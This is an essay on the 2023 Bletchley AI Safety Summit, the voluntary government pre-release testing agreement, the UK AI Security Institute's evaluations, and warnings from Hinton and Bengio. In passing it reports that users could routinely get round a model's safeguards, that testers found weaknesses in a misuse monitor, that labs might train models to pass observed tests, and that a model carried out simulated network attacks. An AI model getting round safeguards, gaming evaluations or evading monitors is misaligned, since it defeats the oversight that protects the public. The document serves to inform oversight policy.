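Clifford went to Beijing with some of the summit team and found officials and companies more willing to talk than anyone had expected. He later thought the timing had helped. In the autumn of 2023, US export controls on advanced chips seemed to be working, and people in China's AI industry felt far behind, which gave them a reason to talk. A few months later, Huawei's chips were improving and confidence had returned. He doubted that even a weak declaration would have been possible if the summit had been held in May 2024, though he admitted this might be too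 pessimistic.

He argues that a policy window opened because one side was losing. This is hard to check because it rests on his reading of the mood in Beijing. China had other reasons to attend the summit, including a chance to meet the US on equal terms.

During the visit, Clifford heard a presentation on AI risk at the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute. It covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and autonomous replication. He found the list extremely similar to what he would see on an effective altruism forum. He said he did not know how much of the resemblance was causal, while his interviewer, Jordan Schneider, thought the Chinese discussion derived from the Western one. Schneider is probably partly right. Autonomous replication is a more distinctive concern than biological weapons and is closely associated with ARC Evals and the researchers around it, so a Chinese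 institute is less likely to have arrived at it independently.

### One thin agreement and one thicker one

Clifford described the summit as two projects. One was meant to be global, and the organizers said from the start that they expected its results to be thin. The other was among Western countries and their partners, and he called it "quite thick and getting thicker". The programme followed this division.

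| Session | Who took part | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November | 28 countries including China, the EU, companies, academics and civil society | Bletchley Declaration |
| 2 November, chaired by the Technology Secretary | Ministers from the 28 countries, including China | Agreement to produce a scientific report on AI safety |
| 2 November, chaired by the Prime Minister | Ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies, without China | Agreement on government testing of new models |

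MPs asked whether China had refused to join the testing agreement. Clifford said there had been no disagreement, because the organizers had never intended to invite China to that session. He explained that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve customers in each other's markets. The tests would also be intrusive and touch on national security, so they required countries that already cooperated in that area. The attendance list in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) fits this explanation, since the ten countries are the G7 members plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore.

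Clifford also told the committee that there was always going to be a track for allies and a broad one that included China. Having two tracks let the organizers claim that China had signed the declaration and that the US and its allies had a separate agreement that did not depend on trusting China.

### What the declaration commits countries to

The 28 countries and the EU published the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on the first day. Its main provisions are these:

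- Developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing and evaluation.
- The countries encourage developers to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities.
- The countries will work together to identify shared risks and build scientific understanding of them, while each develops its own policies under its own laws.
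- They will support international research on frontier AI safety and meet again in 2024.

The declaration contains no thresholds, penalties or body to check compliance. A country could attend the next meeting and do nothing else without breaking any specific promise. When the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked whether the declaration was binding, Clifford replied that it was a communiqué and "not a treaty". The duties it describes fall mostly on companies, which did not sign it, and the countries only encourage them to act.

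Clifford still counted the Bletchley Declaration as progress, because it was the first statement by so many governments on what frontier AI is and what its dangers are. Even the definition had been contentious. He said the summit left three questions open. Countries disagreed about whether developers should release their models openly for anyone to use and modify, and about how far harms such as discrimination count as safety problems. Poorer countries also wanted to know what place they had when only a few companies could afford to build the models.

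The declaration's wording can be used to test the advocates' influence. A leaked draft that Fortune (2023) described two weeks earlier called for "clear evaluation metrics", tools for safety testing and more public expertise. The final version replaced "clear" with "appropriate", which lets each government decide what is enough. The language of evaluation matches what Shevlane and colleagues had proposed in May. But by October the White House and several companies were using it too, so the overlap is only moderate evidence that their paper was the source. The declaration, which 28 governments negotiated, warns of "catastrophic" harm but does not mention extinction, the Center for AI Safety's central word.

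Schneider suggested to Clifford that Bletchley had been an easy case, since it is not hard to agree that a new technology is important. Clifford accepted that this was fair, but argued that a written text establishes some common language for later, when relations may be worse. He also told MPs that in the summer the organizers would probably have been content just to get AI safety onto the international agenda.

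Martin defended the event more broadly. He thought calling it a "summit" had been a mistake, because the word led people to expect leaders arguing over a binding text until four in the morning, whereas Bletchley was more like a conference. The UK had not won a competition to host it, as cities do for the Olympic Games, so he thought the alternative was no meeting.

Some international discussion of AI risk was likely even without Britain, because members of the European Parliament had already asked for a summit, the G7 had started its own process on AI, and the UN was setting up an advisory body. The UK's organizers probably influenced the timing, the focus on frontier models, and China's presence in the same room as the American companies.

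### The complaint that the summit shut people out

On 30 October more than 100 civil society organizations wrote to Sunak. Connected by Data, a data campaign group, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents most British unions, and the Open Rights Group. In Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), the groups complained that the summit had marginalized the "communities and workers most affected by AI" while a few companies sought to shape the rules.

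They objected to both the guest list and the agenda. Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* quotes their description of civil society's involvement as "selective and limited". UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions, reproduces the passage in which they complain that the agenda dwelt too much on remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Kate Bell of the TUC pointed out that AI was already affecting who got hired and fired.

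Earlier that month, Clifford had announced on X that there would be only 100 places because the venue was small (Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*). But the government had chosen the venue. The limit also didn't determine who would get a place, and the companies' chief executives did.

After the summit, Clifford and Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for AI policy, answered the critics before the Commons committee. Mian said that the press had "massively oversold" the division between groups worried about present harms and groups worried about existential risk. The government had published the names of the civil society organizations that attended, and Mian didn't think they all belonged to either camp. The government had also held discussions before the summit with the Royal Society, the British Academy and techUK, an industry body. None of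 the three represents workers, so these discussions do little to answer the TUC's objection.

Clifford had a better answer on the agenda. He rejected the split between short-term and long-term risks, and said one of the roundtables had been about bias and other social harms. There the institute's researchers showed that a language model gave less ambitious advice when details in the question suggested that the person asking was working class. The organizers did put this concrete, present-day harm in front of ministers and companies. Clifford also acknowledged that the summit's main subject was catastrophic risk.

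Mian described the government's wider policy as a division of labour. The summit and the institute concentrated on frontier safety because it needed new public expertise, while existing regulators would deal with harms in their own sectors. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, was not persuaded that the regulators' part was working. He noted that the UK's voluntary standard for public bodies to disclose how they used algorithms had produced only six reports in more than a year. Meanwhile the White House was drafting detailed requirements for its agencies on matters such as policing, asylum and housing. Mian conceded that there was more to do on transparency. Clark's evidence strengthens the civil society letter, because the subjects it proposed for the agenda were not getting much attention elsewhere in the British government either.

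Martin also worried about attention, but from a different starting point. He divided the people at Bletchley into those who feared extinction, optimists such as Meta's Yann LeCun, and "securo-pragmatists" like himself, who saw a series of manageable but separate problems. He wrote that governments had once prepared in good faith for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" and had paid less attention to the ordinary software flaws behind years of theft and disruption. He feared the same could happen with AI. The comparison is suggestive, but it favours his side because the great cyberattack did not happen, and nobody could know in 2023 whether a comparable AI disaster would.

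He also thought the organizers had kept a reasonable balance between working with the large companies and avoiding regulatory capture. Clifford's later career makes that harder to judge. He told MPs in 2023 that he sat "on the other side of the table" from the companies. He went on to advise the next prime minister on AI until the summer of 2025, and according to his website he now leads international affairs at Anthropic, one of the three companies at the Downing Street meeting. His new job shows how easily a small group of people moves between these roles. It is not evidence that he favoured Anthropic in 2023, and the testing agreement placed some demands on the company.

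### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The organizers wanted the next summit within six months because they expected new models by then. South Korea agreed to host it, and France agreed to host the one after. Asked whether those summits would also be about safety, Clifford said that the UK had pitched them as AI safety summits and the hosts had accepted on that basis, but that the hosts would decide the content.

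The hosts used that freedom to broaden the agenda beyond safety. South Korea held the AI Seoul Summit with the UK in May 2024 and gave innovation and inclusion as much prominence as safety. Frontier AI risk remained a major topic there, and 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing a model. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and much of the programme concerned jobs, investment, the environment and AI in the public interest. The US vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The US and the UK declined to sign the closing statement, and the British government complained that it contained too little on national security.

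India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, focusing on development and wider access to AI. Martin had predicted after Bletchley that India, Brazil and Nigeria would not accept an Anglo-American conversation for long, and the choice of host and theme supported his prediction. The regular summits continued, as did the scientific report that ministers had commissioned on the second day at Bletchley. But catastrophic risk from frontier models, which Clifford and Black had built the first summit around, was no longer the summits' main subject.

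## The government testing agreement and what came of it

On the second day of the Bletchley summit, nine AI companies and a group of allied governments agreed to work together on testing the next generation of AI models. The agreement gave no government a legal right to see a model or stop its release. Over the next two years the UK institute tested more than 30 models, some of them before release, and by 2026 it had deeper access than in 2023. But companies could still refuse, as Anthropic did in September 2026.

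### What the companies and governments agreed

The UK government published the agreement on 2 November 2023 as a chair's statement, which is a host's summary of a meeting. It lists ten allied countries, the EU and nine companies, counting Google and its subsidiary DeepMind as one: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Matt Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that seven of the nine had already made voluntary commitments at the White House. The organizers added Mistral, a French company that focuses on open models, and Elon Musk's xAI.

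The agreement applied to "the next generation" of models, which Clifford expected in 2024. It set no threshold of cost, computing power or capability, so a company could decide whether a new model counted. Tests before and after release would cover risks to national security, safety and society.

The wording is cautious. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and governments planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". The text leaves open how early a company should hand over a model, what kind of access testers should get and whether the company must fix any problems the testers find. It sets no penalties and gives no one the power to delay a release. Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed to provide access, but the published text contains no explicit promise to do so. He admitted that "in theory, they can renege and walk away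 from it tomorrow."

The UK was in a weak position because one provision had each government arrange outside testing of the models developed within its borders, then share the results with countries where companies released them. Eight of the nine companies were American, so the US had the stronger claim to test most of the important models, though the text allowed the UK to claim an interest in protecting its own citizens.

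In its press release, the UK government claimed only that governments have a role in seeing that outside testing occurs. A week after the agreement, a minister went further, telling Parliament that Britain had secured "Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, found few details about the promised early access.

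The new institute's founding paper also gave it a limited role. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers told Parliament that the institute was "not a regulator", would not label any system safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Its tests would give companies and governments early warning, and others would decide how to respond.

### Clifford's two arguments for government testing

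Clifford gave MPs two reasons why companies should not be the only ones to test their models. The first was that companies lack the intelligence agencies' secret knowledge of the most extreme threats. A company can ask its model about biological weapons or cyberattacks, but without that knowledge it may not recognize a dangerous answer.

The second was competition. Clifford thought OpenAI had acted responsibly in waiting so long to release GPT-4, but that it could do so only because it had no serious rival in chatbots at the time. Each extra month of testing delays sales, and he expected very strong pressure to release the next model early.

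The argument from secret knowledge is the better case for a government tester, since a nonprofit such as METR could also stand outside the commercial race but would not have classified information. The argument from competition also counts against a voluntary agreement, because a company in a hurry has the same reason to cut short the government's tests as its own. This was happening within three months. China Daily, relaying a *Financial Times* report of February 2024, wrote that people close to the companies had urged the institute to work faster and pointed out that no law made them change or delay a product because of its findings.

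Emran Mian added a third reason. Nobody yet knew how to evaluate these models well, and governments often pay for research at such an early stage because private firms have too little reason to.

### How the institute got access

The bargaining had begun before Bletchley, over the "early or priority access" that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised Sunak. As TIME reported, officials had negotiated the wording but not its technical meaning. They first asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model freely, so a leak would give others a company's most valuable property. The companies, which also worried that other governments would then ask for the same, refused. Officials dropped the request and conceded privately that it had been a mistake.

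Clifford gave MPs a different account that November, saying that the government had "not asked at this stage" for full weights because the tests did not need them. He may have meant only the access agreements then under negotiation, but his answer left out a request that had strained relations with the companies a few months earlier.

A second dispute was about privacy. The institute would be running its tests on the companies' own servers, and some researchers worried that a company could watch the questions and train its model to pass. The two sides settled on these terms:

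- The companies would keep no logs of the tests, and individual testers would not have to identify themselves.
- The testers would not enter classified information.

To meet the second condition, the testers replaced dangerous subjects with harmless ones. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one. This substitution limits Clifford's first argument, because the testers could not include the secret knowledge in their questions to the model, though they could still use it to choose a good substitute and judge the answers.

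In February 2024 Hogarth announced in *Third progress report* that the institute had begun testing models before release, but he didn't name the models. Two months later Politico reported that the institute had failed to get early access to some companies' models, and in May the Commons committee took up the complaint. It asked the government to list the models tested before release, the findings, and any changes the developers had made or refused to make. According to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, the committee also wanted ministers to name any developer that had refused access, because it said a refusal would contravene the reported Bletchley agreement. A breach would be hard to prove, because no company promised in the published text to hand over a particular model by a particular date.

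The government answered the committee in January 2025, after an election had brought a different party to power. According to Whittaker in *Governance of AI*, it said that many details of the testing were commercially sensitive and could not be published. Work to secure access agreements was still going on, according to the law firm Wiggin. MPs still had no list of who had and had not cooperated, fourteen months after Bletchley.

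Three people told TIME that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch, and two of them said it had found no significant new risks. Google released the model three days after Hogarth's report, which supports his claim that testing had begun. In the spring of 2024, the institute tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with its US counterpart. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred that the access had been shallow because Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. This is an argument from silence, but it fits what the companies had agreed to.

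The British and American institutes then tested two models together before release. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the tests in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Joint tests on a version of Claude found that users could "routinely" get around its safeguards. By November 2024 the British institute had evaluated 16 models, at least three of them before launch. Ilott and Leung, its director and chief technology officer, stressed in *Our First Year* that these tests were not "government safety certificates" and that the institute could not publish all its results.

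The institute got deeper access in 2025. It tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent that do not refuse harmful requests, which made it easier to measure what the models can do because testers didn't have to defeat their safeguards first. The testers could also read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for misuse. They found more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its products, its policy enforcement and the training of its filters in response, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. This is the clearest case in which government testing before release made a product safer. It also met one of the committee's 2024 requests, because the public learned that a developer had acted on the findings.

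CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that by mid-2026 the institute had agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister told Parliament in May that the institute had engaged with "all the frontier companies" before they released models, though engaging with a company does not necessarily mean testing its models. Four months later Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the decision worried people in Whitehall and at the institute. Anthropic had been one of the institute's closest partners, and no rule required it to continue.

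### One test, from access to published result

The institute's work on an earlier model in the same family shows how a government can benefit from a good test. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the British institute was the only government body outside the US to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

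The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the two kinds of cyber test the institute used. Capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, measure separate skills. The institute also simulated whole attacks, in which the model has to carry out many steps in the right order.

BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks No AI Could Solve* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level challenges, a level no model had managed before April 2025. It also reports that the model completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack would take human professionals about 20 hours. The model averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

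Ten attempts are too few to fix the success rate precisely. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs from about 7 to 65 percent. The practical danger depends on repetition, too, because an attacker can try again. If the true rate were 30 percent and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be:

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83 percent

The institute limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended company networks that an attacker had already entered, and warned that its simulations differed from real networks in important ways. In a real company, an attacker might get caught on the second attempt, which would make the calculation above too pessimistic.

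The government couldn't use this result to block the model, and Anthropic had already decided to restrict it. But the result gave officials an independent check on a company with a commercial interest in calling its product uniquely powerful. They could warn organizations with poor defences that an intruder might now need less skill, and decide which public systems to repair first. In May ministers were asked in Parliament whether they would change a cyber security bill in response to such models.

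Repeated tests also let officials measure how fast AI was improving. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A newer version of Mythos completed all the institute's attack simulations, so the institute will need harder ones to measure the next model's progress.

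### Evaluators inside the companies, and audits in law

By early 2025, Irving had told TIME that some experiments needed to rule out dangerous behaviour could be done only at the companies, at least with the remote access the institute then had. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that proposed addressing this limit with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. He committed Anthropic to hosting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same.

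Amodei's essay came out two days after Ticong's report that Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.1 from the British testers. The two decisions are compatible, since a company can open itself to some evaluators and not others, but together they show how much choice the companies kept over who evaluated them. An embedded evaluator may learn far more than a remote one, but depends on the company for a desk, a login and permission to publish, which makes independence harder to protect.

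American lawmakers have tried to take some of that choice away. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The auditor would have checked compliance with the law rather than tested the models' capabilities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks but doesn't require them to use any.

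In 2026, the US federal government also moved toward testing models before release. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that companies were still submitting models voluntarily while officials considered an executive order to make testing compulsory. In July 2025, a British minister asked about mandatory testing promised AI legislation (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Another minister, asked a similar question that October, said the institute worked "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" and had tested over 30 models, according to Parallel Parliament.

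### Did voluntary testing delay binding rules?

Critics suspected from the beginning that the agreement would take the place of a law. In November 2023, von Thun argued in *Rishi Sunak's AI plan has no teeth* that governments needed to legislate and should not let large technology companies take the lead. In *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, Hersey (2025) described the companies' enthusiasm for voluntary tests as part of an effort to prevent strict British and American rules.

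Ministers used the agreement to answer calls for a law. After the King's Speech of November 2023, which lists the bills a government plans to introduce, MPs asked Michelle Donelan whether an AI bill was coming. According to the UK Parliament transcript, she said no, then cited the government's spending on AI safety and its "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing".

This is weak evidence that the agreement prevented a bill in 2023. The March white paper had already left AI to existing regulators, seven months before Bletchley, so Donelan was giving a new argument for a settled policy. In February 2024 the government conceded that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced systems, and said it would consider binding requirements.

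The claim is stronger for the years after the 2024 election. Labour had promised binding regulation of the few companies building the most powerful models. In January 2025 it planned to consult on a law and to give the institute a statutory basis, but by late 2026 the institute still had none. Successful voluntary testing made the delay easier to defend. But ministers also wanted investment from the same companies and had reason to stay on good terms with them, which could explain the delay even without the agreement. Irving acknowledged a similar problem inside the institute: "We want to preserve our relationships with labs."

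The agreement's defenders have better evidence for their own claim that the voluntary years built what a binding system would need. Anthropic's *Third-party testing* argues that practice runs should come before a formal regime, so that everyone learns which tests work. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a gradual start, but it was right about the state of the science. In the summer of 2023 the leading outside evaluators were still drafting their standards, and the department had one researcher with frontier AI experience. A law passed then could have compelled companies to hand over models, but few people in government would have known how to test them. By the end of 2024 the institute could run several testing exercises at once. It had also begun controlled studies of whether a model's help makes novices better at potentially harmful tasks. These studies are slower and more expensive than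 asking a model questions.

Cooperation may also have brought deeper access than a law would have. A law written in 2023 might have required access to the version the public would use, since that was the principle Clifford described to MPs. OpenAI later offered versions without refusals and its monitor's internal reasoning, whereas a company under compulsion might have given only the legal minimum.

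But the refusal over Mythos 5.1 makes this a poor argument for keeping testing voluntary. A law could set a minimum level of access and leave companies free to offer more. Lack of expertise was a good reason to wait in 2023, but the institute had largely fixed that by 2026. Parliament would still have to define which models must be tested, limit how long the tests may take, and decide who can act on a bad result, a power that the 2023 agreement gave to no one.

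## Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the scientists' warnings

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio warned that humans might lose control of AI, and LeCun argued that they were wrong. Hinton drew attention to the problem without proposing a policy, while Bengio proposed many. Governments did not adopt the more demanding ones, but they agreed at the Bletchley summit to produce a scientific report, which Bengio chaired.

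Scientific standing is an unusually strong form of what Kingdon called a claim to a hearing. A paid advocate usually has to ask for a meeting and can expect questions about who is paying. The difference was visible at a Senate hearing on 25 July, where Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell testified beside Dario Amodei of Anthropic. All three wanted outsiders to test or audit AI models. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, joked that Bengio's honours would take the rest of the afternoon to list (U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024), while Senator Josh Hawley began his questions by asking Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, reportedly $300 million for at least 10 percent.

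Hinton and Bengio were also warning about a technology they had helped to create, which ran against their apparent interests, whereas a nonprofit that raises money to reduce a danger has an apparent interest in warning about it. Unlike most lobbyists, the two men could approach eminent Chinese scientists as colleagues. But a prize for work on neural networks is much better evidence that someone understands these systems than that they can forecast their progress or design a law.

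### Hinton leaves Google

*The New York Times* reported on 1 May that Hinton, then 75, had left Google, where he had worked since it bought his company for $44 million in 2013. He worried that fake text and images would leave people unable to tell what was true, that AI would destroy jobs and that "bad actors" would misuse it (Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*). In March he had told CBS that he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years but now thought it might take 20 years or less.

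The newspaper implied that he had left in order to criticize Google. Hinton denied this the same day, in a post reproduced in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023). He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly. The denial made his warning more credible, because people could not easily attribute it to a grudge. He had also given up a job to speak, though at 75 this was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been for a researcher in mid-career.

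In Kingdon's terms, the resignation was an event in the problem stream. It did not make the technology more dangerous, but it showed officials that one of the people who understood it best was worried enough to leave. The Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) said that sounding alarms about AI had become a popular pastime, and that insiders' concerns were attracting particular attention. Hinton said he was getting a request to talk every two minutes. *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* (Royle, 2023) reported that the White House, Senator Bernie Sanders and Elon Musk all wanted his advice.

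Hinton offered no policy proposal, so nobody can trace a particular policy to his departure from Google. "I'm not a policy guy," he said, and he regretted that AI had no simple remedy like "stop burning carbon". Vice President Harris met the heads of four AI companies three days after the article about his departure, probably too soon for the article to have prompted the meeting. His effect on the extinction statement is clearer, because his early signature probably helped Dan Hendrycks recruit others.

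### Bengio and Russell in the Senate

Bengio fully fit Kingdon's definition of a policy entrepreneur. He had helped conceive the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI and co-chaired the Canadian government's AI advisory council, so he already knew how officials worked. Between January and early September 2023, he advised on the pause letter, co-wrote the May paper on model evaluation, testified in Washington and joined the UK taskforce's advisory board. He was also very persistent, which is the third resource Kingdon lists.

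In his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) he explained the control problem by comparing an AI system's goal to a contract. No contract can cover every circumstance, so a contractor can keep to the letter and defeat the purpose. A developer who gives an AI system a goal faces the same difficulty. Bengio then named four conditions for major harm:

- Access: who can use powerful systems, and under what rules.
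- Misalignment: a gap between what the system does and what its operators and society intend.
- Intellectual power: the quality of the algorithms and the amount of computing power and data.
- Scope of action: what the system can affect, since one that controls weapons can do more damage than one that controls a building's heating.

The list was useful to legislators because they could act on one condition without waiting for scientists to solve the others. Bengio proposed licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems, registration of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and limits on releasing advanced models. He also wanted a treaty and a UN agency. He praised the UK taskforce as an example of how to begin, some weeks before the government announced that he was advising it.

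Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, told the senators that Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that machines might take control. He compared humanity's response to sending an out-of-office reply to an email from aliens announcing their arrival. He wanted a kill switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers, and compulsory recalls of systems that violate the rules.

Blumenthal immediately took up the joke, saying "we have to be back in the office to answer that email". The scientists plainly influenced how he talked about AI, but the evidence that they changed his policy is weaker. Before they spoke, he said he had concluded that the US needed a regulatory agency, and he presented licensing and independent audits as building on an earlier hearing. He had read their written testimony by then, but said it reinforced fears people already had.

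### A third of the budget

On 24 October Bengio, Hinton, Russell and 21 others published a short paper that turned the warnings into demands. The authors included Andrew Yao, China's first Turing Award winner, the economics Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted governments to:

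- require the registration of models and the reporting of incidents
- protect whistleblowers
- monitor the development of models and the use of supercomputers
- get access to advanced models before release, to test them for dangerous capabilities
- hold developers liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented
- prepare to license or pause the development of exceptionally capable systems

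Until such rules existed, the paper said, companies should state in advance what they would do if a model showed particular dangerous capabilities. The idea was not new, since Anthropic had published a policy of this kind in September.

The paper gave no calculation for the one-third figure, which was less than Bengio had asked for in July, when he told senators that the world should invest at least as much in protection as in making AI more capable, or at least half of the combined total. A third would still have been a very large increase. A later version of the paper put safety at 1 to 3 percent of AI publications, so if spending followed the same pattern, safety's share would have had to grow roughly 11 to 33 times to reach a third.

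One of the authors wrote online that industry had not participated. The leading labs had not taken part as organizations, but several authors had commercial ties. The later version disclosed that Jeff Clune advised Google DeepMind, that Anca Dragan had joined it after the paper was written, and that three others had founded or were running companies.

A second set of demands came from a meeting that Bengio, Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University had convened earlier in October at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The statement came out on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the signatories believed AI might pose an existential risk "in the coming decades". They repeated the one-third demand and called for stricter controls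 than the October paper had. They wanted governments to define red lines, and developers to show regulators, during training and before release, that their most advanced systems would not cross them. Anyone running a system that did cross one would have to shut down every copy immediately.

Hinton did not sign the statement, although *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists him among the signatories of later statements from Beijing and Venice. It was signed by HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, where Clifford had heard the presentation on AI risk. The statement shows that senior Chinese scientists would put their names to such ideas in both languages, but not whether the ideas reached China from the West. None of these scientists spoke for the Chinese government, and people who accept an invitation to such a meeting are likely to be worried already.

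Dated documents trace the demand for AI model registration to mid-July, when Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto and two co-authors proposed national registries for large models. Bengio linked to their article in his testimony two weeks later. Hadfield also co-wrote the October paper and signed the Ditchley statement, both of which called for compulsory registration. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Redefining AI governance* credits the Ditchley recommendation to work by her and her collaborators. Hadfield directed the institute, which gave it a reason to favor her, but the dates support its account. The Bletchley Declaration did not call for model registration.

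### From a climate panel to a safety report

The proposal that governments did take up, for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), was years old. The IPCC reviews research for governments, which then approve the summary of each report line by line. Canada and France had proposed a similar panel for AI in 2018, which became the Global Partnership on AI, an international body to which Bengio contributed. In July 2023 he co-wrote a paper suggesting an international commission to build expert consensus on advanced AI. Ursula von der Leyen called for a global panel in September, as did Eric Schmidt and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman in October, citing the IPCC as a model. Bengio had proposed the idea before the British government adopted it, but so had several others, and the government could have taken it from any of them.

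A week before the summit, the UK government also published a review of its own, the *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, which surveyed what the most capable models could do and argued for more research into the risks. At Bletchley, ministers agreed to support an international report on the same subject. The government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) says that Britain, as host, had commissioned Bengio to lead it.

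Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the report was "inspired by the IPCC", though he was careful about the comparison. Governments would nominate experts, mostly academics from outside government, so that all 28 countries could take part equally. He counted persuading Bengio to be chair as an achievement for Britain. This suggests the government needed Bengio more for his standing than to supply the idea. Other countries could accept a report led by a Canadian laureate with a seat on a UN scientific advisory body more easily than one led by a British official.

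The summit's results left out much of what the scientists had asked for. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records some of their requests under "more ambitious policies", which participants agreed to discuss at later summits.

| What the scientists asked for | What happened at Bletchley |
|---|---|
| A third of AI research budgets for safety | No spending target |
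| Compulsory registration of models | No such requirement |
| Government access before release | Voluntary testing, agreed with allied governments only |
| Proof of safety before release | Left for later summits |
| Red lines and rapid shutdown | Discussion of an off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure |

The scientific report survived because it cost little, bound nobody and suited governments that disagreed about much else. Ministers had asked for an account of capabilities and risks, so governments could support it without accepting a policy. Its experts also had more freedom than the IPCC's authors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) says they had "full discretion" over its content. This made the work faster, but governments could more easily ignore a text they had not approved.

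An interim edition appeared on 17 May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, with an advisory panel of 30 countries, the EU and the UN (UK government, 2024). By then the organizers had renamed it from "State of the Science" to International Scientific Report (*30 countries to contribute to international scientific report on advanced AI safety*). The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit. It had 100 expert authors, including nominees of 33 countries and intergovernmental organizations, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The second edition, published in February 2026, drew on more than 100 experts and nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. It recommended combining several safeguards, including capability evaluations and incident reporting, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies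 AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

Britain had agreed to run the secretariat until the countries found it a permanent international home, and in 2026 it was still inside the AI Security Institute. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created its own 40-member scientific panel on AI, which is closer to the permanent body wanted by those who had called for an AI equivalent of the climate panel.

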